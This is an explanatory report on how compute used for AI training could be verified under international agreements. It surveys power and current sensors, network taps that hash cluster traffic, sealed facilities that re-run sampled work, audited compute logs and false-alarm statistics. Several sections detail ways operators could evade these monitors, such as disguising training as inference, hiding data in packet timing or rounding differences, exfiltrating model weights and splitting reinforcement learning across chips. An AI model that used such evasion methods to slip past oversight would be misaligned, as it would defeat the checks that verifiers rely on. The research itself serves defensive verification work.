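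An information barrier for AI chips would be harder to build than one for warheads. A warhead doesn't change during an inspection, and the device has to work only for a short time. A monitor for training would have to run for months, on many chips, while the operator's software and models changed. Kimpson's recordings of declared work from a single day were a poor match for the same work on other days, so the device would probably need regular updates. Both sides would have to inspect every update, since each could be used to hide something in the device.

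Rahman and Tajdari's classifier performed worst against disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked. An information barrier that satisfies the operator by being open to inspection could therefore make the verdict less reliable.

A bare verdict is also hard to dispute, because if the device shows a red light and the operator denies wrongdoing, neither side has a recording to examine. The device could store encrypted recordings on site that the two sides could open only together, and publish a hash of each one so that nobody could replace it later. But the secrets would then remain after the measurement, and the operator would have to trust that the other side couldn't access them.

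## What more access buys: network taps, re-run samples and workload logs

A power meter, however precise, can't show which model a company is running or what its customers are doing with it. Two proposals from 2026 would give a verifier much more information. One would fingerprint all the data that enters or leaves a cluster and later re-run random samples of the work that produced it. The other would have AI companies log every job by its purpose and let auditors test the logs.

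### Rules that totals can't check

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that knowing the number of training operations, or the share of compute spent on training, isn't enough to catch secret AI development or use. Cankaya's examples are rules that the United States and China might agree on:

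| Possible rule | What the verifier would have to examine |
|---|---|
| Advanced models must reason in text that people can follow | The model's design and the text it produces |
| Developers must report every model during and after training, and commit to its checkpoints and training data | Whether each training run matches a reported model |
| Only approved models may run, even inside the company that made them | Which model produced each output |
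| Nobody may use approved models for fraud, covert influence campaigns or other listed purposes | What users asked for and what the model answered |

A total would help a little with the reporting rule, because an unreported run leaves some compute unexplained. It wouldn't help with the rule on forbidden purposes, since a chatbot uses about as much electricity writing a fraudulent email as an honest one. Cankaya considers this kind of misuse the hardest violation to detect, and reasons that a system that could catch it could also catch unapproved models and secret training. Such a system would need evidence that identifies every forward pass.

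The argument is convincing for these four rules, but it doesn't apply to a ban on training at a particular site or a cap on the site's total computation, because coarse measurements bear directly on what the ban or cap restricts. Cankaya also expects the choice of rules to depend largely on what states can verify. Governments with only power meters might therefore settle for rules they can check with those meters. Such rules could matter less as developers learn to build better models with less compute.

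### Fingerprinting everything that leaves

A hidden computation is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes tapping every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic, and the verifier would keep only the hashes. If the operator can later show that its declared work produced exactly that traffic, the verifier knows that, apart from small leaks, no undeclared results left by cable.

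The taps are part of a "Secure Gateway Device", which could sit just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Data travels in packets, each with a header that includes its destination. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so they could carry hidden messages. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry messages too. A separate processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier along its own optical fibre.

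If one side chose the random numbers, it could use them to send messages. The operator and the verifier therefore each supply a device that picks a number and commits to it. Both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

A malicious chip can be almost impossible to recognise. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits or altering its layout. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers would both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

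Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side watch the other's devices. A passive splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, copies the light in one fibre into another. The operator uses a splitter to copy everything the verifier's hash processor sends. The operator also calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the processor sent anything else.

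The processor could still hide a message in the exact timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and then back to light before sending it on. The operator could change the hashes during this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's processor for comparison.

In this arrangement, each side has to trust its own processors, the splitters and the physical security of the site, but the two sides don't have to trust any of the same processors. This is easier than trusting a shared processor, because a splitter is a piece of fused glass that inspectors can examine under a microscope and sample for laboratory testing.

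### How many samples to check

The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the traffic they were computed from. The odds of detection follow the same arithmetic as in Shavit's chip inspections. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, whatever the size of the cluster.

That may not be enough to catch the theft or secret export of a model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers would send out up to 40 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would be 25 seconds of traffic. If an operator sent the model out under a false description, it would make up about 0.03% of that day's records, and 3,200 checks on the day's traffic would have a 60% chance of finding it. If those checks were spread over a year's traffic, the chance would be about 0.25%.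 The verifier would need about 11,000 checks every day to have a 96% chance of catching a single export. More efficient data formats would reduce the total traffic and make the model easier to find.

### A sealed facility for the checks

Cankaya's system overview proposes running the checks in a sealed facility inside the operator's data centre, perhaps no bigger than three server racks. The facility would contain three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The verifier sends its choice of hash through a one-way link. The operator supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the work. Each cluster confirms that the traffic matches the hash, re-runs the work and checks whether it complies with the rule. If the three clusters agree, the facility releases a verdict to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves the facility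 and an investigation begins.

Shavit's scheme required a single cluster that both sides trusted, whereas here each side relies on its own. But re-running AI work takes powerful GPUs, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a much simpler computer that stores the operator's claimed result. This computer gives the GPUs only the inputs and compares their answer with the stored one, so a compromised GPU never receives the result it would need to fake a match.

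The facility can run any program on the samples, including factual checks, such as which model produced an answer, and checks that take judgement, such as looking for signs of fraud. Cankaya suggests using AI agents as inspectors, though they would make mistakes. The verifier could also recheck old records with better software, so an operator would have to hide its violations from future inspectors as well as present ones.

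A hardware error or a bug in the inspection software could make an honest operator fail a check. If operators can blame every failure on a malfunction, the checks won't deter them, but an agreement would also collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to settle in advance how they would investigate a failed check, but leaves the procedure to others.

### What a breach would expose

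The verifier would receive only hashes and verdicts, plus any labels the operator chose to add, such as "file download". The operator would have to store the traffic for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take at most 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they calculate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The archive would also be an attractive target, since anyone who broke into it could read a year of customers' conversations.

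The hashes reveal much less, but if each one covered only a few words, the verifier could still recover text by hashing every likely phrase and looking for matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could identify phrases of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

The sealed facility is the most sensitive place, because the verifier's computers there would handle the operator's weights and its customers' text. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest cluster could leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the other two, so the two sides would have to set how often clusters could disagree before it counted as suspicious. The three clusters would also need different hardware and software, because a shared flaw could defeat all three. A government could build a replica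 to look for such flaws in private.

Besides installing the taps, the operator would have to cut off every other route out of the cluster, including hidden radio transmitters and signals sent along the power lines. Cankaya calls for constant monitoring of who enters the building and which machines they touch, radio and sound sensors that can send the verifier only an alarm, and random inspections of the optical parts. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new chips.

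### What the taps would miss

Network taps make it harder to get the results of hidden computation out, but they don't stop the computation itself. One large leak also remains, because a re-run doesn't always produce exactly the same text, due to small rounding differences. The operator can hide information in whatever differences the verifier tolerates.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could therefore leak 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer. The remedy is to make AI calculations exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for one of its largest models, apparently with little loss of speed.

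A related proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, would measure this leak. The verifier would test how well a permitted computation predicts each token that left the cluster. Better predictions leave less room for hidden information. This computation could be re-run in an enclosure controlled by either side, or a zero-knowledge proof could replace the re-run. The proposal includes only a plan for a prototype.

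Some hidden work would need hardly any bandwidth, because an operator could run a secret experiment and send out only a few numbers describing the result. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faked hardware failures alone could carry about 1,000 bits a day out of a large cluster. They conclude that a verifier needs separate evidence of how much computing the chips are doing.

The design also suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so the verifier can draw a boundary around them and tap a modest amount of traffic. For training, the verifier may need to draw the boundary around the entire cluster or else tap the much faster connections that carry gradients between chips, probably by sampling them. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work at those speeds.

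Nobody has built the complete gateway. Earlier devices have scrubbed packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, but Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at 39 megabits a second. They estimate that 100,000 GPUs would produce traffic at about 8,000 times the simulation's speed. They expect a small demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Cankaya also lists more basic unknowns, including what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre and how to power the taps securely.

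### Logging compute by purpose

A company could account for its compute much sooner by keeping better records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let an outside auditor verify the figures. They aim to slow AI development by moving compute away from "capabilities" work, which is anything that helps make AI more capable.

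The company would start by logging every job in a database, with its GPU-hours, GPU type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also record their code and data. For inference, it would log the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It would also log the conversation, unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep it.

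AI tools and staff would then sort the jobs by purpose and convert the GPU-hours of different chips into a common unit. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work takes 66% of the compute before the slowdown and 20% afterwards, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51%.

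These categories depend on a job's purpose, which physical sensors can't detect. Two training runs may draw power identically even if one tests a safety method and the other a better chatbot. The log can also record inference as capabilities work when it generates training data. But Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define, and many projects serve both safety and capabilities. They would count any job that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer.

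The public would see only percentages and project descriptions. To check the entries, an auditor would probably need to see some of the code, data and conversations behind them. A breach of the database could therefore expose trade secrets and customers' text in readable form, whereas a breach of the verifier's store of hashes would expose very little. But companies could start without new hardware, guards or a sealed facility, because the basic version needs only logging software, people to classify the jobs and an auditor.

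Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They particularly worry that companies could use outside compute that doesn't appear in the log, or classify capabilities work as something else. Either could happen without an outright lie if staff kept choosing the interpretation that suited the company. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires.

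They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have a strong reason to cheat. This figure is an estimate and doesn't come from a trial. In a blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they aren't very confident in any of its details. They also use a 15% cap on capabilities work to estimate the effect of a slowdown. If the 6% error is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than the cap allowed.

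A 6% error is also a lot of compute for a large company. If the company had the equivalent of a million H100s, the error would equal 60,000 of them. At 10^15 operations a second each, they could perform 10^26 operations in 19 days. Audited logs would therefore be more useful for showing a broad shift in how a company uses its compute than for ruling out a single forbidden training run.

### What a power meter could add

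Like Baker and colleagues, Lifland wants auditors to check declared jobs and look for undeclared compute (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026). Lifland expects both to be necessary for nearly every plan to slow AI development, including plans that make companies wait before using a new model internally or get approval before training one.

A power meter can help find hidden work at a known site. Suppose a company's log lists 10,000 A100s as idle. An idle A100 draws less than 100 watts, so the chips should use less than 1 megawatt in total. If they were multiplying matrices at nearly 400 watts each, the meter would show about 4 megawatts. The same reading could reveal a secret experiment whose results never pass through a network tap. Falsifying the log wouldn't change the reading, as long as the meter belonged to the verifier.

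The meter is less useful when the chips are already busy, but more access would help then too. Kimpson and colleagues' upper bound on hidden computation is much tighter when the verifier can re-run the declared work and measure the energy it uses. A sealed facility could re-run the work, and the network taps could help the verifier confirm that the declared work ran in the first place.

The logs could also support the signature check that Kimpson tested, which flags any work that doesn't match recordings of the operator's declared work. Inspectors could use a complete log to see which kinds of work they need to record. It would also help them resolve alarms, since they could look up what each chip was supposed to be doing at the time.

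A site meter uses standard technology, works with existing chips and doesn't need an archive of customers' conversations, but it can't show whether the company has put a job in the wrong category.

Physical sensors could also be useful before the more ambitious systems are ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A power meter can't show what a model is used for, but it could easily show whether a data centre that was supposed to be shut down was running again.

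## Whether developers and regulators could trust such monitoring

Physical monitoring needs the chip owner's agreement, and it is worth installing only if a regulator would act on the readings. A developer that agrees could lose secrets, face false accusations or let hostile equipment into a secure building. A regulator could be falsely reassured by a sensor that someone has tampered with or that covers only some of the chips.

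### What a developer would be letting in

Even coarse readings reveal some facts about a model, such as how long each training step takes. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from nuclear arms control for AI agreements, Daley (2026) expects that as AI gets better at analysing data, verifiers will detect more violations but also infer more about everything else. A developer therefore has to consider what someone could extract from stored recordings years from now. The safest answer is to limit what the sensor collects, for example by using a slow meter, because later analysis cannot recover details that were never recorded.

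Baker and colleagues warn that the sensor itself could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, watch the devices being made, scan the finished ones and take a random sample apart. The devices should also have no internet connection, so that they can't easily send data out and nobody can send an order to many of them at once. A coil of wire is easy to check this way, but the electronics that digitise and store its readings are harder to check and a more likely place for a spy to hide something.

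A false accusation could cost a company money and expose the code that the sensor was designed not to access. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond in steps. It would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, and demand more intrusive checks only if doubts remained. In extreme cases, it could ask the operator to switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per H100-hour, a rate the report uses in one of its cost estimates, pausing 10,000 chips for a day would cost about $480,000. Whether a developer could accept such pauses depends mainly on how often they would happen.

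The main argument for sensors is that they require less access than the alternatives. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes inspectors who work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. Such inspectors could make unapproved training very hard to hide without waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart also conclude that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. But inspectors with that much access would see far more than a power meter could record, and a company or government that refuses them might still accept the meter. Sensors would still require some access, because people would have to install them, guard them and investigate alarms. They could therefore reduce the number of inspections but not replace them.

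No AI company or cloud provider appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a regulator's power sensors on its chips. In the best-known company proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI firms in September 2026 to admit embedded outside evaluators (McKay, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*). Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government in a letter for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter shows some support inside the companies, but employees can't offer access to a data centre on their employer's behalf.

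### What a regulator would need to know

Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Regulators could therefore learn something new even from an unreliable meter, provided that nobody treated a lack of detections as proof of good behaviour.

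The regulator would first have to settle who owns and guards the sensor, because an operator can forge readings that pass through its own software. Baker and colleagues expect operators to trust an international body as verifier more readily than a rival state, because the international body has less reason to steal secrets or sabotage equipment. But such a body could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

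Making sure that sensors cover enough chips is harder. Suppose a company owns 200,000 H100s and 95% of them have sensors. At 10^15 operations a second each, the other 10,000 could perform 10^26 operations in less than four months. Baker and colleagues think that narrow margins of error might require a sensor for every AI chip in every data centre, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Small sites would also need monitoring. Scher and Thiergart point out that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a model together, and that a state trying to hide a large run would have good reason to split it up.

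A correct finding of "training" also would not show a regulator what the model is for, what data it uses or how dangerous it is.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power readings alone would be enough to classify the work of a well-resourced state. They saw more promise in restricting the hardware. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough for the text that users send and receive, but too slow for the gradients that a large training run must exchange. Inspectors would need to see the wiring and monitor the chips, but wouldn't need the code. Such a limit would avoid many arguments about ambiguous readings, but it would make the chips less useful for legitimate training.

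### Why most alarms could be false

A classifier that detects nearly all training can still produce mostly false alarms, because hidden training is likely to be rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training windows and 3.06% of the others. Suppose a regulator uses it on 100,000 windows, and one in 1,000 contains hidden training. It would flag about 99 of the 100 windows with hidden training and about 3,057 of the 99,900 without it, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

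In general, if *p* is the share of windows that contain training, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

If *p* were 1% instead of 0.1%, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The regulator doesn't know *p*, and any alarm about a company that never cheats would be false.

Repeated observation can help a lot. Suppose one chip in 1,000 trains constantly and the rest never train. Before any alarm, the odds that a given chip is training are 1 to 999. Each alarm multiplies those odds by 0.989/0.0306, or about 32, if the classifier's errors are independent between windows.

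| Alarms in a row on the same chip | Odds that it is training | Share of such chips that are training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 2 | About even | 51% |
| 3 | 34 to 1 | 97% |

A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever causes one error often persists. When Kimpson tried one of the classifiers published with *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* on new recordings, it flagged every window of ordinary prompt processing, so repeated alarms on that chip would have been the same mistake repeated.

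In the worst case, 3.06% of permitted jobs always look like training and the rest never do. A third alarm is then no more informative than the first, and 97% of the flagged chips are still doing permitted work. Even if only one permitted job in 1,000 is persistently mistaken for training, about half of the persistent alarms will be false. The verifier could stop these alarms by inspecting such a job once and adding its pattern to the list of permitted work, but the operator could then disguise training by imitating that pattern.

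Misses can persist in the same way, since a disguise that works in one window will probably work in the next.

### Alarms across 10,000 chips

Kimpson's monitor combines several windows before raising an alarm, but it still raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single GPU. At the same rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day. If each took an inspector half an hour to resolve, nearly 570 inspectors would have to be working at all times.

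A false-alarm rate estimated from one alarm, on a GPU that was mostly idle, is unreliable. Kimpson's approximate upper limits are 0.6 false alarms an hour for an idle chip and 6.3 for one generating text, which would mean up to 6,000 and 63,000 an hour across the site.

A useful test would have to be far longer than Kimpson's, which covered little more than a third of one chip-day. If a site with 10,000 chips is to have no more than one false alarm a day, each chip can average only one every 10,000 days. Even if no alarms occurred, a verifier would need about 30,000 chip-days of permitted work to show a rate that low with 95% confidence, for example 1,000 chips running for a month.

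The verifier could act only when many chips raise an alarm at once, because a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips together, while chance errors should be scattered. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds. At Kimpson's rate, about three of the 10,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment. If the verifier checked every second and acted only when at least 20 chips were in alarm, chance alone would trigger a response about once in 150 years. By Shavit's figures, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year, so it should still be easy to detect if the monitor recognises it as training. However, the verifier would miss a fine-tuning job on eight chips.

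The figure of 150 years depends on false alarms occurring independently on each chip. But the chips run similar software in the same building, so an update, a cooling problem or a newly released model could affect thousands of them together. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. If the same change affected a whole site with 10,000 idle chips, the number falsely flagged at any time would rise from about 10 to 900.

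If the same disguise fools the monitor on every chip, watching 10,000 chips is little better than watching one. A verifier therefore needs to test the monitor on many chips, over many days and with different kinds of honest work, and measure how often its errors occur together, which no existing experiment has done.

### Reinforcement learning is untested

The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The model makes these attempts by running inference, so much of the computation in such a run looks like permitted work.

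Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for roughly a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every token the model generates. But chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. If they reach 10% of their peak speed while generating and 40% while training, generation takes up about 57% of the chips' time. The share rises if the developer discards the model's weaker attempts.

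None of the detection studies, including the simulations of a whole data centre's power supply, lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's undisguised training runs consisted of supervised learning, multi-GPU training and LoRA fine-tuning.

In the closest tests, an operator hid training by alternating it with inference. Kimpson's monitor detected every complete burst of training, while Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only about half of the hidden training until they retrained it. A per-chip monitor might therefore detect the weight updates in a reinforcement learning run, at least if the same chip does both the inference and the updates.

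An operator could instead generate attempts on some chips and update the weights on others. Monitoring could then correctly identify each chip in the first group as running inference, yet miss that all of them were contributing to a training run. Those chips could be in a separate data centre permitted to run only inference. Catching this would require evidence of where the generated text went, which a power sensor can't provide. Scher and Thiergart focused on the first phase of training, but accepted that agreements might eventually have to cover inference and later phases of training.

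### The dispute over seven inspections

The argument over how many doubtful signals to investigate has a precedent. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so some signals would need on-site inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspections.

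Daley describes both numbers as political judgments, rather than seismological findings, about how much doubt a government should accept, given that inspectors could also be spies. Better instruments would have narrowed the disagreement, but someone would still have had to decide how many doubtful signals to leave uninvestigated.

Sensors would have to improve greatly before a verifier could inspect after every alarm. If a treaty allowed seven inspections a year at a site with 10,000 chips, each chip could cause a false alarm only about once in 1,400 years. No test of a single-chip monitor has come close to showing a rate that low. Until then, the verifier would have to pool its evidence, settle most alarms by asking questions, or use its inspections on a small sample.

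The outcome in 1963 also suggests that governments could end up regulating only what the sensors can verify, even if what they leave out is more dangerous. For example, they might agree to ban very large training runs but drop limits on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning during the negotiations.

Daley thinks the difficulties make one another worse. More assurance requires more disclosure, but limits on disclosure leave doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could go on developing AI, so the agreement would only reduce the chance of a surprise. This is weaker than a cap and should tolerate more error, because a country that missed a run would lose a warning but would not necessarily be bound by limits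 its rival had broken.

Daley acknowledges a limit to the analogy. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. If a lead in AI could give one country a lasting advantage, the leader might have no interest in being monitored, however good the sensors were.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues accept that every verification method has weaknesses and propose combining six layers of methods. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, verify compliance without the other layers.

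| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Flaws in existing chips may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-running declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
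| Interviews | Employees who reveal violations unintentionally | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Physical sensors are on this list because they could help account for all the computation at a site. Baker and colleagues consider the simpler task of telling training from inference only a supplement, because that distinction is too coarse to verify most rules on its own. Most experiments with power and current readings have tested this simpler task.

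If the six layers fail independently, they can catch most violations together even when each is unreliable. If each has a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six miss it is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. The layers can also strengthen one another, because evading one may involve more people who could report the violation. An operator who wants to defeat a sensor may need engineers to design the deception and technicians to install it. Hiding a data centre from satellites by building it underwater would mean hiring one of the few companies that can do so. Many people already work on large models. The published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

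Escape is more likely if several layers share a weakness. If one flaw lets the operator defeat all three technical layers, for instance by compromising the equipment that analyses their evidence, the chance of escape rises from 1.6% to 12.5%. If the operation also needs so few people that each of the other three layers has only a 10% chance of catching it, the chance of escape is 73%.

Baker and colleagues identify several trends that could cause such joint failures. AI systems may take over the work of engineers, leaving fewer people who could report a violation or inadvertently reveal one in an interview. Training may spread over many small collections of chips that the technical layers don't cover, although this could require more accomplices. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, a violation may fall within the sensors' margin of error.

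Multiple layers of monitoring also can't make up for a task that none of them does well. An operator who wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If the verifier has a 98% chance of catching hidden training at known data centres but only a 40% chance of finding a secret data centre, the operator will build a secret one, and better power meters at the known sites won't help find it.

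The reply is therefore a good defence of imperfect sensors only where the other layers of evidence also exist. Baker and colleagues say that the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because they need no new hardware, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

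### Who builds and pays for the technology

A small, closely connected group of people is developing these methods, and many of them want AI agreements to succeed. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the builders as "a small group of engineers". Kulp co-wrote the six-layer report, the current-probe study and the work on reconstructing text from expert selections. He also leads a project at MATS, which supported Kimpson's experiment. Kimpson and the current-probe team both used hardware at Amodo Design. Rahman, Scher and Cankaya have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Scher has also proposed an international agreement to restrict large training runs.

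Much of the money for this research comes from philanthropists concerned about the risks of AI. The RAND centre that produced the six-layer report lists Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn among those who made or recommended gifts, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. Baker and colleagues report that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024, and that Longview announced an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms, including some for verification. These sums are small compared with the cost of the chips, since $10 million would buy about 330 H100s at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume.

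The field's supporters also organize most of its meetings. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, started a workshop on treaty verification that drew about 40 people. The version posted to a discussion forum lists Kulp, Cankaya and Petrie among the participants, along with staff of the security company TamperSec. The group is growing, and the meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a major computer security conference in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

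None of this makes the measurements wrong. The researchers have published data and code, and some of the most damaging results are their own, such as Kimpson's finding that two published classifiers failed in opposite ways on new recordings. The larger problem is that the same people have usually designed both the monitor and the attempts to fool it. A state trying to evade monitoring would have more money, more time and a stronger motive than they do. Baker and colleagues want outsiders to attack the monitors, perhaps through an international competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, or with the help of intelligence services. They would hold the contest after the first pilot programmes and before the equipment is mass-produced.

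As of December 2026, no government, company or treaty appears to have adopted physical sensors to verify AI training. David (in Somerville) wrote on 1 December that the technical tools for verifying a treaty "aren't ready to deploy today". The closest thing in everyday use is the data cloud companies already collect for billing and fraud detection. Ansari reports that this data includes chip-hours, power draw and network use, and rates it ready for monitoring now. But it covers only each company's own machines, and a regulator would have to trust the company that supplied it.

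Pilot projects have begun with other methods. The UK AI Security Institute has used security features in chips to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. A comparable trial of power sensors would need a company to allow them in a working data centre, with real customers and training runs, and to let outsiders publish how often the alarms were wrong.
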